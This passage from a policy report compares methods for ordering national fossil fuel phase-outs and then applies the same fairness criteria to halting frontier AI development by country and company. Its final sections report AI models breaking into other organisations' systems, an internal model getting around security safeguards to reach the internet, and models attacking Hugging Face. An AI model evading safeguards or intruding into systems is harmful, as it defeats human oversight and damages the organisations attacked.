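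Calverley and Anderson's looser target, a 50% chance of staying within 1.7°C, gives Group 1 until 2045 and Group 5 until 2062. Poor producers therefore have a strong economic interest in a higher temperature limit. But many poor countries are also highly vulnerable to warming, and governments of climate-vulnerable countries in the global South have called for more ambition on 1.5°C. Calverley and Anderson conclude that later dates alone cannot make the phase-out fair, and that rich countries must also transfer large sums to poor ones.

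### One figure for capacity and dependence

Income without oil and gas combines capacity and dependence in a single figure, which makes the ranking simple but hides differences that Muttitt and Kartha consider important. The table gives Calverley and Anderson's figures for several producers, with end dates for the central case.

| Country | Income per head | Oil and gas share of GDP | Income without oil and gas | End date |
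|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | $95,108 | 40% | $57,065 | 2034 |
| Norway | $65,905 | 14% | $56,678 | 2034 |
| Canada | $51,481 | 10% | $46,385 | 2034 |
| Saudi Arabia | $49,216 | 50% | $24,608 | 2039 |
| Oman | $30,654 | 36% | $19,619 | 2043 |
| China | $16,659 | 3% | $16,160 | 2043 |
| Chad | $1,654 | 27% | $1,208 | 2050 |
| Mozambique | $1,302 | 8% | $1,198 | 2050 |

Norway and Qatar have almost the same score, yet Qatar would lose 40% of its economy and Norway 14%. A Qatari might reasonably object to the same deadline. Calverley and Anderson answer that Qatar would still be rich afterwards. That is true on average, but the transition would disrupt Qatar much more than Norway.

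The same problem appears among the poorest producers. Chad and Mozambique differ by only $10 in income without oil and gas, so both have until 2050, although oil and gas supply a much larger share of Chad's economy. Under Muttitt and Kartha's principles, Mozambique should stop sooner than Chad. The two approaches do agree in one respect. Calverley and Anderson leave no room for new fields anywhere, so Mozambique's 2050 date would cover only its existing output.

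China can keep producing oil and gas for four years longer than Saudi Arabia because its average income is lower, even though oil and gas contribute just 3% of China's GDP and half of Saudi Arabia's.

### Measuring dependence directly

The Civil Society Equity Review's *An Equitable Phaseout of Fossil Fuel Extraction* (2023), which a large coalition of campaign groups and trade unions supports, starts with a global path to 1.5°C that assumes low energy demand. It then slows or speeds up each country's phase-out according to how much the country relies on fossil fuels for its own energy, government revenue and jobs. Each kind of dependence counts for more in a country with little capacity to manage the transition. If Norway and Iraq relied equally on oil revenue, Iraq would get more time.

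The Review also assesses coal, oil and gas separately. China could therefore have a late date for coal, which provides many jobs and much of its energy, and an earlier one for oil.

The Civil Society Equity Review sets even earlier deadlines for the richest producers than Calverley and Anderson do. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Germany and Canada would have to end all extraction by 2031 at the latest, and Norway by "the very early 2030s". Poor and highly dependent producers could take until 2050.

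The two studies agree closely about who should stop first and when the last producers should finish, but they are not independent. The Review states that it builds on Calverley and Anderson's dates. Muttitt commented on drafts of the earlier study, and he and Kartha publicly supported the Review.

The Review understands fairness differently. Calverley and Anderson divide a budget, so their tables can look like a list of rights to extract. The Review rejects the idea of such rights because it regards extraction as a source of pollution, corruption and human rights violations rather than a benefit to be handed out. Like Muttitt and Kartha, it would instead share out the social disruption of stopping.

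The Review also considers its deadlines for poor producers unachievable without financial support. It conservatively estimates that this support would need to be at least hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Countries with above-average capacity per head would pay, including France and Japan, which extract little fossil fuel themselves.

### Lebdioui's index

A later proposal gives dependence a much smaller role. *Differentiated Phase-Out Index (DPOI)* (Lebdioui, 2025) scores producers on four criteria and assigns those with higher scores to earlier phase-out waves. Lebdioui, of the University of Oxford, submitted the index to the presidency of the COP30 climate conference in 2026. The submission covers 91 producers, and his online tool ranks 78 of them for oil. The tool's citation for the index lists the University of Oxford but no journal.

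The formula is:

score = ⅓ carbon intensity + ⅓ historical emissions + ⅙ income + ⅙ export independence

Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide released in producing each barrel, before anyone burns it. Historical emissions are the country's cumulative total. Income is the country's World Bank income group, and export independence is the share of its exports that are not fossil fuels.

Two-thirds of the score therefore comes from emissions and only one-third from a country's ability to cope with stopping. If each criterion runs from 0 to 1, a rich, fully diversified producer with very clean wells and few past emissions would score one-third. A poor producer with few past emissions that exports only oil would score the same if its extraction was the dirtiest in the world. The two would have the same place in the order, although stopping would be far harder for the poor producer.

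There is a climate case for setting earlier end dates for countries with higher emissions per barrel. If the world is going to burn a given amount of oil, it is better to take it from the wells that emit least. But emissions per barrel depend partly on geology and the quality of equipment, which poor countries often lack the money to improve. Gas flaring in Nigeria, for example, adds to the emissions of each barrel. Paying to reduce it might do more for the climate, and for people in the Niger Delta, than bringing forward Nigeria's end date.

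The tool offers a "conservative" scenario, in which each wave makes the same cut in production, and a "distributed" one, in which the cuts vary by wave. In both, world oil production falls by 60% by 2050, so some countries would still be pumping oil when Calverley and Anderson's schedule has ended production almost everywhere.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about removing or capturing carbon dioxide. According to IISD (2024), oil and gas production must fall by at least 65% by 2050 in 1.5°C scenarios with feasible and sustainable amounts of both. Production must fall much faster if less removal or capture is available. Calverley and Anderson allow no extra fossil fuel production on this basis, because they consider large-scale carbon removal too speculative. Lebdioui's later producers would therefore gain time by relying on technology that might not become available.

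### Why Norway, Saudi Arabia and China change places

Calverley and Anderson would have Norway stop in 2034, Saudi Arabia in 2039 and China in 2043. This order follows directly from each country's income without oil and gas. Under Lebdioui's criteria, the order of the three countries depends on which criterion is applied.

Norway's high income counts towards an early end date, but income is only a sixth of the score. Its exports are mostly oil and gas and its extraction is relatively clean, which both count towards a later date. Saudi Arabia is in a similar position, since oil dominates its exports and Gulf producers also have low emissions per barrel. China has a lower income than either, but it should stop early on two other criteria, because it has emitted more carbon dioxide than any country except the United States and exports little fossil fuel. Lebdioui's weights could therefore give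 China an earlier date than Saudi Arabia, and perhaps than Norway.

Norway would also benefit from an optional criterion in Lebdioui's tool that lowers the score of countries that generate a large share of their electricity from renewables. This rewards past effort, but it is backwards as a measure of capacity, because a country that already has clean electricity can give up fossil fuels more easily.

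Other methods would reorder the countries again. CSE, a research organisation in Delhi, starts with historical responsibility and then considers whether a country can withstand the economic and social effects of stopping. *Turning out the light* (2023) examined fifteen criteria from the academic literature. It found that the order of countries changed with the criterion and that using any single one could lead to ill-considered results. Some important criteria, such as a government's ability to carry out a transition, had no agreed measure.

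The methods that emphasise capacity nevertheless agree about Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom, which have rich, diversified economies. The disputes mostly concern countries that are rich but dependent on fossil fuels, or large and only moderately well off. These include some of the world's biggest producers.

### How sensitive are the dates?

Calverley and Anderson chose the 20% transfer through repeated trials and discussions with IISD and outside reviewers, not by deriving it from a principle of fairness. They looked for a figure that gave every group a feasible schedule while moving as far as possible from the status quo.

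A simpler calculation, in which production falls in a straight line from January 2022, shows how much the end dates depend on the size of the transfer. With the published transfer, Group 1 would finish in 2035 and Group 5 in 2053, fairly close to the dates from the S-shaped curve. Halving the transfer would move Group 1's date to about 2038 and Group 5's to about 2047. Doubling it would bring Group 1's date forward to 2028 and push Group 5's into the 2060s. A government that disliked its date could therefore ask for a different percentage without disputing any of the science.

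The data are also weak. Calverley and Anderson found usable figures for oil and gas as a share of GDP in 60 of the 88 countries. They assumed 1% for the rest, which together produce only 1.7% of the total. The figures came from various websites, and only some included indirect effects on the economy. Those for Norway, Canada, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan all came from one trade news article about Russia. Calverley and Anderson acknowledged these problems and grouped countries partly to reduce their effect.

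Norway's date is secure despite this. Oil and gas would have to make up about 37% of its GDP, instead of 14%, for Norway to fall to the level of the lowest member of Group 1. Saudi Arabia is closer to a boundary. If its true share were 60% instead of 50%, it would move to Group 3 and could continue until 2043.

Russia matters more because it produces almost 15% of the world's oil and gas, about half of Group 2's output. Its income without oil and gas is only slightly above the cut-off. If oil and gas contributed 30% of its GDP instead of the 19% in the data, it would join the countries that receive extra budget. The donor group would lose nearly a quarter of its production, and the poorer groups would have less extra budget to share among more output. A different measure would therefore leave the allocation between groups unchanged only if the countries that moved were small, whereas Calverley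 and Anderson argue that it would change only which countries belong to each group.

Estimates of the carbon budget are uncertain too. In the worst case, warming could trigger natural releases equivalent to 145 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, leaving a budget even smaller than the one for a 67% chance. But 100 billion tonnes of proven carbon removal would relax the schedule for a 67% chance to roughly match the central case.

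The budget has since shrunk to 150 billion tonnes, according to the Global Carbon Project's 2026 estimate. If oil and gas still received 60% of it, as in Calverley and Anderson's central case, they would have about 90 billion tonnes, or four years of production at the rate used in the study. If the proportions between groups also stayed the same and a straight-line decline began in January 2027, Group 1 would finish in about 2032 and Group 5 in about 2040. Compared with the same straight-line calculation for 2022, the richest producers would lose about three years and the poorest about thirteen. Setting aside part of the budget for cement would make these dates earlier.

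Phase-out dates of 2034 and 2050 would therefore no longer limit warming to 1.5°C, although people still quote them. The poorest producers would lose most of their extra time because all producers, including the rich ones that were supposed to leave them room, kept extracting at a high rate.

### Would governments game the ranking?

The political theorist Lukas Slothuus has warned that governments would game an official ranking. A small change in what they report might be enough. In Calverley and Anderson's figures, Equatorial Guinea's income without oil and gas is $7,715 per head, just $215 above the line for Group 5. If its government reported that oil and gas made up 62% of GDP instead of 60%, the country would drop below the line and gain five years. It might be able to do this without lying, since there is no universal standard for reporting the industry's share of GDP.

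Some criteria are harder to manipulate than others. A country cannot change its historical emissions, although it can argue about the date from which to count them. Governments could influence the share of fossil fuels in exports, and Lebdioui's income bands create further thresholds at which a small change in income could affect the end date. The carbon intensity criterion could usefully encourage producers that want a later date to repair leaking equipment and stop flaring gas, though inspectors would still have to confirm that they had.

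Governments might also try to raise production before negotiators fix the starting point. Calverley and Anderson used 2018 output, which nobody could alter afterwards, but a new treaty might choose a later year. Any country that expected a share in proportion to its output would then have a reason to drill more before then.

Giving each country its own date instead of grouping countries would remove the sudden jumps at group boundaries, but the result would depend even more on poor national data. Averaging over several years would reduce the effect of a single manipulated year. One of Lebdioui's optional criteria does this by measuring income without oil and gas over 2017 to 2021. But old figures miss real changes, so a country whose economy had collapsed since 2021 could receive a deadline suited to a much richer one.

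## Have rich fossil fuel producers accepted going first?

The COP28 agreement, reached in Dubai in 2023, calls for a transition away from fossil fuels "in a just, orderly and equitable manner". That wording would fit a schedule that closed Canada's wells years before Chad's, but it would also fit an arrangement in which each government moves when it thinks its economy is ready. The agreement sets 2050 as the date for the whole world to reach net zero emissions, but it gives no country a date for ending extraction.

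McDonnell (2025), in *The next fossil fuel showdown is brewing at COP*, quotes the climate researcher Arunabha Ghosh, who saw "profound ambiguity" in the phrase. Producers have made use of that ambiguity. Sultan Al-Jaber, the Emirati minister and oil executive who presided over COP28 and championed the agreement, told fossil fuel executives two years later that he expected world oil consumption to stay level for decades. The Peruvian newspaper Gestión reports, in *Brasil propone hoja de ruta para que los países abandonen los combustibles*, that Saudi Arabia's government played down the commitment as one option on an "à la carte" menu.

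### The dispute over a roadmap

Brazil, which hosted COP30 in Belém in November 2025, wanted governments to agree on how to carry out the Dubai decision. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva called for a roadmap, and more than 80 countries supported the idea. They included Vanuatu, Kenya and Australia, according to Morgan's *Two energy roads, different futures for world's climate* (2026). The Global Observatory's *The Path to Transitioning away from Fossil Fuels after COP30* (2025) reports that at least 29 parties warned they would not support an outcome without a roadmap.

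They did not get it. UN climate decisions require consensus, and AFP's *Brazil eyes fossil fuel roadmap 'that unites'* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia, Russia and India opposed any explicit mention of fossil fuels. The supporters also accounted for only about 7% of the world's fossil fuel energy production, according to an estimate made during the talks and cited by the German broadcaster DW. A coalition that small cannot decide the order in which other countries stop, though it can set an example.

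André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over COP30, then offered to write a voluntary roadmap outside the negotiations.

### Did Santa Marta or the roadmap set different dates?

In April 2026, before Brazil had finished its roadmap, 57 countries, including Canada, Norway, Australia and Nigeria, met in Santa Marta, Colombia, to discuss how to carry out the transition. Calverley and Anderson's end dates for Canada and Nigeria are sixteen years apart, so the meeting was a natural place to discuss who should stop first. UA.News' *Brazil presents roadmap for phasing out fossil fuels*, which summarises a DW report, describes talks about national plans, subsidies, finance, trade and support for workers, but mentions no dates for particular producers. Germany, France and the Netherlands later published their own transition plans, but these contain no new commitments.

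Brazil published its roadmap on 3 November 2026. The 182-page document sets no targets or deadlines and gives no country a date for ending production, according to *Brasil entrega ao mundo o mapa dos fósseis que ainda não fez* (2026), an analysis in the Brazilian business magazine Exame.

The roadmap's method, called the Belém Readiness Approach, nevertheless uses much the same information as the proposals for sequencing. Each government considers how exposed its country is to fossil fuels and how able the country is to change, separately for energy demand, energy supply and the wider economy. In each area, the answers place the country in one of four profiles, each with a suggested series of measures.

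Calverley and Anderson used their measure of capacity to set phase-out years, but Corrêa do Lago's team did not take that step. Under the team's document, governments assess themselves, there are no cut-off scores, and no country, including Brazil, is assigned a profile. Two similar producers could therefore choose different profiles, and nobody would have the authority to correct either. CEBRI, a Brazilian research institute, favours tying timing more closely to assessment, with several measures of each country's circumstances determining how fast it phases out fossil fuels.

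The roadmap does contain a sequence, but it is a sequence of measures:

- Until 2028, governments concentrate on institutions and national plans, and begin reforming subsidies and cutting methane leaks and routine gas flaring.
- In 2029 and 2030, they concentrate on electrification, renewable energy, grids and storage.
- From 2031 to 2033, the main effort moves to reducing production.

The reasoning is that producers can cut output as demand falls and alternatives become available. This is hard to reconcile with the calculated dates. Under Calverley and Anderson's calculations, the richest producers would already have cut oil and gas output by 74% by 2030. The Civil Society Equity Review would have the United States and Canada end production by 2031, the year cutting production becomes the roadmap's priority. The roadmap also warns that expanding production while demand falls deepens dependence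 on fossil fuel infrastructure and increases the risk of stranded assets.

A ranking of countries would have been difficult to publish. At Belém, Brazilian officials said privately that 80 countries supported a roadmap and 80 opposed it, although some of the countries counted as opponents later disputed this. According to Exame, a document that singled out countries would probably not have kept Saudi Arabia and Russia in the talks. Folha de Pernambuco's *Brasil apresenta mapa do caminho para acelerar saída dos combustíveis fósseis* reports that Ana Toni, COP30's chief executive, said Brazil's position was very different from that of Guyana, Norway, the United States or Canada. She concluded that each needs a different transition, but did not say which should finish first.

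The COP30 Presidency included common but differentiated responsibilities among the roadmap's guiding principles. Fanny Petitbon of the campaign group 350.org welcomed the roadmap but complained that its emphasis on equity did not lead to different timelines or financial obligations, according to Down To Earth's *COP30 fossil fuel roadmap calls for national transition plans* (2026). Her criticism seems fair, because governments can endorse differentiation in this form without learning what it would require of them.

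Brazil has not yet applied the method to itself. Lula asked his ministries to deliver guidelines for a national roadmap by February 2026, but the guidelines reached the energy council's agenda only in September. Five days before the global roadmap came out, the state oil company Petrobras announced another discovery off the mouth of the Amazon.

### How COP31 ended without a cover text

Corrêa do Lago presented the roadmap at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, and told delegates it was "not related to the negotiations" (Dunne, 2026, *Fossil-fuel roadmap presented at COP31*). The conference ended on 22 November 2026, two days late, without an agreed cover text, the political statement that sets out a conference's overall message.

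Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the conference, proposed an "Antalya pact" that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries also criticised the lack of progress on finance, including indecision over a proposed $120 billion target for adapting to climate change.

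Each omission made the other harder to fix, because poor exporters and donors can each reasonably wait for the other to act first. If a poor oil exporter such as Nigeria endorses an end to fossil fuels before seeing any money, it risks losing revenue for the kind of promise that rich countries have broken before. A donor government that offers money before seeing any commitment on fossil fuels has no assurance that production will fall.

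India's position shows the connection between finance and a fossil fuel phase-out. It opposed naming fossil fuels at COP30, and just before COP31 its environment minister contrasted an earlier $100 billion finance target with a need he put at $3 trillion.

But more money would not win over every opponent. Saudi Arabia would have no claim to outside support under Muttitt and Kartha's principles, so a larger fund for poor countries would give it no reason to accept losing its oil income. It could tolerate either a text that ignored fossil fuels or no text at all, while the countries that wanted stronger language could only choose between a weak agreement and none.

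The dispute in Antalya was still about whether the text should clearly address fossil fuels. Governments were not close to negotiating whose production should end first.

### What wealthy producers plan to extract

Calverley and Anderson's central schedule would have the United States, Canada, Australia, Norway and the United Kingdom end oil and gas production by 2034, but none of them has adopted that date.

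The United States is the world's largest producer of both oil and gas. President Donald Trump increased subsidies for fossil fuel producers in 2025, and the country formally left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, according to pv magazine Australia's *Fossil fuels are doomed* (2026). Trump also signed a law in July 2025 that requires 30 sales of drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico, the last of them in 2040. A company that bought rights at that sale would start exploring six years after the country's calculated end date. Any agreed order would therefore have to begin with a country that is encouraging more production and has left the main climate treaty.

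In November 2025, Canada's federal government agreed with Alberta to support a new pipeline that would carry at least a million barrels of oil a day towards the Pacific. In September 2025, Australia approved its North West Shelf gas plant to operate until 2070. Australia also supported a roadmap at COP30 and went to Santa Marta, which suggests that neither step required much of it. Norway, which also went to Santa Marta, offers companies new drilling licences every year.

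The United Kingdom has gone furthest of the five. Its government confirmed in November 2025 that it would not license exploration for new fields, but would allow some drilling beside existing ones. The decision cost less than it would have in the 1990s, because the North Sea's oil and gas were already running down. By November 2026, Gestión was listing the UK with Canada and Brazil among the countries looking at ways to increase production.

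Two wealthy countries have set end dates for oil and gas production. France passed a law in 2017 to end it by 2040, and Denmark decided in 2020 to end it by 2050. But Denmark had only about 0.1% of world output and France 0.01%. Together they produced roughly 1/300 as much as Calverley and Anderson's richest group, and both end dates are later than the one Calverley and Anderson calculated for that group.

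The French and Danish dates look better against a looser target. RenewEconomy's *Pouring oil on climate fire* reports that the research group Climate Analytics has proposed that advanced economies become free of fossil fuels by 2050 and all countries by 2070. Warming would peak at 1.7°C before falling back below 1.5°C. Even on that schedule, existing and approved fields would meet demand, so the new fields that the United States and Norway hope to find would not be needed.

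### Would other producers fill the gap?

Wealthy producers usually defend continued extraction by arguing that others would replace their output. By this argument, if Norway closed its fields, its customers would buy from Saudi Arabia or Russia, and Norway would lose income without helping the climate. Norway can also argue that its extraction is cleaner than most.

Economists generally reply that the replacement would be partial. When one country withdraws oil from the market, the price rises. Other producers respond by pumping more, but consumers also respond by using less. The share of the original cut that survives as lower world consumption is approximately:

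d ÷ (d + s)

Here, when the price rises by 1%, consumption falls by d% and other producers raise output by s%. If d is 0.2 and s is 0.3, the share is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40%. For every ten barrels that Norway left in the ground, other countries would produce six more and the world would burn four fewer. Other producers would replace all ten only if consumers ignored the price, or if those producers would expand without a higher one.

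The elasticities are uncertain, and they change over time because drivers and oil companies can adjust more over ten years than over one. Peter Erickson and Michael Lazarus of the Stockholm Environment Institute estimated in 2018 that each barrel California left undeveloped would reduce world consumption by between 0.2 and 0.6 barrels. At the lower end, the replacement argument is mostly right, since other producers would replace most of the oil, but stopping would still reduce consumption.

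Cutting Norwegian oil production can lower global emissions even if the replacement oil is dirtier to extract, because most of a barrel's emissions come from burning it and not every barrel is replaced. Suppose other producers replaced six of every ten barrels Norway cut, and their oil caused 10% more emissions per barrel, counting both extraction and use. Those six barrels would emit as much as 6.6 Norwegian ones, so the world would still avoid the emissions of 3.4 Norwegian barrels.

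An agreed order would weaken the replacement argument further. Under Calverley and Anderson's schedule, even the poorest producers would cut output by 14% by 2030, so no country could expand to replace Norway's production. The argument supports refusing to stop alone much better than it supports refusing to go first under an agreement that limits everyone. But no such agreement exists, and each large producer can cite the others as its reason for not seeking one.

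Rich producers can also cite energy security as a reason not to stop first. In 2026, a blockade of the Strait of Hormuz caused what the roadmap describes as the largest disruption in the history of the oil market, and some importing countries rationed fuel. Norway and Canada can present themselves as safer suppliers, and an importer might well prefer that they stop last. The Brazilian presidency concluded instead that dependence on fossil fuels is itself a security risk. Importers that act on this conclusion will reduce demand, but that takes years, and they will still need to buy oil in the meantime.

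### Ecuador's offer to leave oil in the ground

If rich producers will not stop early, they could pay poorer ones to do so. Ecuador tested this in 2007, when President Rafael Correa offered to leave about 846 million barrels of oil under part of Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon. In return, he asked other countries for $3.6 billion over 13 years, roughly half what Ecuador expected to earn from the oil.

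The price was low, at a little over $4 a barrel. Ecuador calculated that burning the oil would release 407 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the price was about $9 a tonne. The real cost would have been higher because other producers would have replaced some of the oil. If 40% of the cut had remained, as in the example above, donors would have paid about $22 for each tonne avoided.

By August 2013 the fund had received $13.3 million, less than 0.5% of the target. Correa abandoned the plan, and drilling in the block began in 2016.

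Potential donors had reasons for caution besides the cost. Ecuador offered them certificates promising repayment if a later government decided to drill, but they would have had to trust a future government to honour them. Paying Ecuador would also have invited similar requests from other countries with oil under their forests.

In an August 2023 referendum, Ecuadorians voted to give up the oil without the money, with about 59% choosing to end drilling in the block. The Constitutional Court had allowed one year to close it down, but the government missed that deadline and said the work would take about five more years.

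## Do the same criteria single out today's AI leaders, and have they shown they would stop first?

Calverley and Anderson had to include 88 countries to cover almost all of the world's oil and gas. The United States and China alone account for almost all the estimated computing power used in frontier AI training, according to a chart by the writer Dror Poleg based on a database of notable AI models. Private companies do most of this work, so an order of stopping would have to cover firms as well as states.

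### Who produces frontier AI?

Nobody measures AI output the way oil is measured in barrels, so researchers use computing power as a rough substitute. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly figures, shows the American share rising from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, but many were less powerful.

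China's share is even smaller when measured by chip ownership instead of location. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. China's total is uncertain because of smuggled chips, which make up roughly a third of it by Epoch AI's median estimate.

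OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), all American developers, used the most computing power in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI perhaps narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind, Anthropic well behind OpenAI, and SpaceXAI probably fifth. Anthropic has since grown quickly. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. China's developers include DeepSeek and Z.ai, but the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

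France has its own developer, Mistral, whose annualised revenue was below $1 billion in late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one Amazon and Anthropic cluster in Indiana.

Other countries have large plans for data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists announced projects with a combined power supply of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Developers may never complete some of them.

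A data centre in the Emirates may belong to an American company. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a firm has its headquarters and the country where the work takes place, and notes that neither connection alone gives a government control. A treaty would have to specify which country counts as the producer. Oil raises the same problem where foreign companies take much of the profit.

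### Capacity and dependence

The United States has the capacity to stop early, since it is rich, has a diversified economy and could support the workers affected. Its dependence on frontier AI also looks low. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. Even if American companies received all of it, that would be about 0.6% of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. By comparison, oil and gas supplied 36% of Oman's GDP in Calverley and Anderson's figures.

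A halt would cause more disruption than revenue figures suggest, because the industry is spending far more than it earns. The Carnegie Endowment puts worldwide investment in data centres at almost $1 trillion. If a halt made investors cancel that construction, builders and equipment makers would lose work long before AI developers lost their customers. But companies could still sell their existing models, and most of the American economy would carry on as before. The United States, like Canada, should be among the producers that stop first, pay their own costs and help others.

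China is a harder case because the criteria conflict. It can raise very large sums for AI. Chatham House, a British think tank, cites a projection of $98 billion for China's AI investment in 2025, against $110 billion of reported private investment in the United States. China's AI firms also earn so little that its economy hardly depends on them. Both facts favour an early date. However, China's income per head was about a third of Canada's in the figures that Calverley and Anderson used, which would favour a later one. The criteria conflicted in the same way over oil, but the conflict matters more in AI because China is one of only two major producers.

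### Historical responsibility and development need

Historical responsibility is hard to apply to AI. Training a model does not use up a shared budget the way extracting oil does, and the harm that MIRI fears most has not happened.

Under a looser version of the principle, the country that has done most to bring the danger closer would stop first. That would again be the United States, which has most of the computing power and most of the leading developers, with China a distant second. The harm so far also involves American firms. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO delays training in company's latest AI model* lists disclosures between July and September 2026 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, mostly during tests. The list may partly reflect which companies disclose their failures, so it is weak evidence that Chinese models are safer.

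Poorer countries' development needs give them a strong claim, but mainly to use AI rather than to build frontier models. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes countries that lack computing power, lose trained researchers to richer countries and have too few people online. Only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. A later deadline to stop building frontier models would do little for these countries, but money for internet connections and access to existing models might help.

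Okolo and Raji also object to dependence on foreign systems designed for other languages and conditions. A licence to use an American model would not remove that dependence. Countries could still train smaller models for local needs under a cap such as MIRI's, but those models would not let them catch up with the leaders.

India's position somewhat resembles Mozambique's before it had any large gas income. India is relatively poor and hopes to build a big AI industry, but it has little frontier production to lose. Muttitt and Kartha's reasoning about new gas fields would suggest that India should not start developing frontier AI. Caney's reasoning would give India a claim either to develop it or to receive something in return for holding back.

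| State | Capacity | Dependence on frontier AI | Past contribution | Development need | Place in the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | High | Low | Largest | Low | First |
| China | High in total, lower per head | Low | Second | Moderate | Disputed |
| France | High | Low | Small | Low | Early, with little to stop |
| UAE, Saudi Arabia | High | Low so far | Small | Low | Early, with little to stop |
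| South Korea | High | Low for models, higher for chips | Small | Low | Early for models |
| India | Low per head | Low | Small | High | Disputed, with little to stop |

No country in the table is both poor and dependent on AI in the way that Chad is poor and dependent on oil. Most of the argument for giving some oil producers extra decades was about countries like Chad. For AI, then, capacity and dependence give the United States a clear reason to move early but give few reasons for any country to move late.

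The Gulf states are a partial exception, because they are under pressure to give up oil and many of them see AI as an industry that could help replace it. A cap that prevented frontier training there would remove part of that alternative, though data centres could still run existing models.

### Who lives on the industry?

The economies that depend most heavily on AI make its hardware. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The insurer Allianz Trade estimates that the world exported $3.8 trillion of AI-related goods in 2025 and that Taiwan supplied 12% of them (Insurance Business, *US AI imports surge, report finds*). That is about $456 billion, or nearly $20,000 for each person in Taiwan. China exported more in total, but less than $500 per person.

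These figures exaggerate Taiwan's dependence on frontier AI. The category includes semiconductors and equipment with many other uses, and the export values include the value of imported parts. Frontier developers did not yet use most of the world's AI computing power in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Taiwan could therefore keep selling chips for other purposes after a halt, though probably fewer of them.

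Taiwan is also wealthy. Under Muttitt and Kartha's principles, it would be closer to Kuwait than to Chad, so it could argue for adjusting more slowly but could not claim aid. Vietnam is poorer and has factories that assemble and test chips. Liu and Turobov link Vietnam's territory to four positions in the AI supply chain but its own firms to only one, so foreign owners would make many of the decisions about jobs in those factories.

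Developers also pay people in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label data and rate models' answers. A halt could end some of this work immediately. Like miners, these workers would be entitled to income support and retraining under Muttitt and Kartha's principle of a just transition. But their earnings are almost certainly too small a part of any national economy to justify giving a country a later date to stop.

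Investors also depend on the industry, for returns on their shares. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Many people will own those shares through index funds without having chosen them. But Armstrong's objection to compensating oil exporters applies here too, because expecting a profit does not give investors a right to keep endangering others. Anthropic had also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress and reduce its revenue.

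### What would the criteria require of firms?

The rule for countries can be tried on companies, though this worked example does not come from any published proposal. The company equivalent of Calverley and Anderson's income without oil and gas is revenue excluding what the company earns from AI models.

Without revenue from AI models, Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta would still have their advertising businesses, and Microsoft would have its software and cloud services. OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost nothing. If a diversified company earned 5% of its revenue from models and a specialised one earned 95%, losing that revenue would cost the specialised company nineteen times as much relative to its size. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would therefore stop first, and OpenAI and Anthropic would get more time.

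The larger companies depend on AI more than their direct sales show. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI. So Microsoft would lose income from renting out computing power if OpenAI stopped, much as Algeria's teachers would lose pay if its oil industry closed. Counting this income probably wouldn't change the order, since Microsoft has many other customers.

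The result has some appeal. Alphabet can afford to stop, whereas an early deadline might bankrupt OpenAI, and a failing company may not guard its models well. But it would let two of the leading developers continue after their rivals had stopped. If superintelligence is a threshold hazard, these are among the last companies that should get extra time.

The result is also hard to justify as fair. Chad's dependence matters because its people would lose schools and clinics and cannot easily move to another economy. A company has no comparable claim to survive. Its employees may need help, but a government can support them without letting the company keep training models.

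Company structure makes the criterion even less reliable. When SpaceX bought xAI, the AI business became part of a much more diversified company, so under the criterion it would have to stop sooner, although its models were no more dangerous than before. Alphabet could gain time by making Google DeepMind a separate company.

For firms, then, dependence is a poor basis for setting dates, and capacity is more useful for deciding who pays. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. These companies could reasonably cover a large share of the cost of inspections and support for workers.

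A common stopping date would also be easier on OpenAI and Anthropic than their dependence on models suggests, because they could keep selling their existing models and no rival could release better ones. In a staggered halt, the companies that stopped first would have models that went out of date while the others improved theirs.

### OpenAI's pauses after safety failures

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September 2026 after an internal model got around security safeguards and accessed the internet without authorisation, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Later that month it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects to free staff for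 security work after its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face.

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". These decisions show that a leading developer can stop valuable work at short notice, which sceptics of a halt might have doubted.

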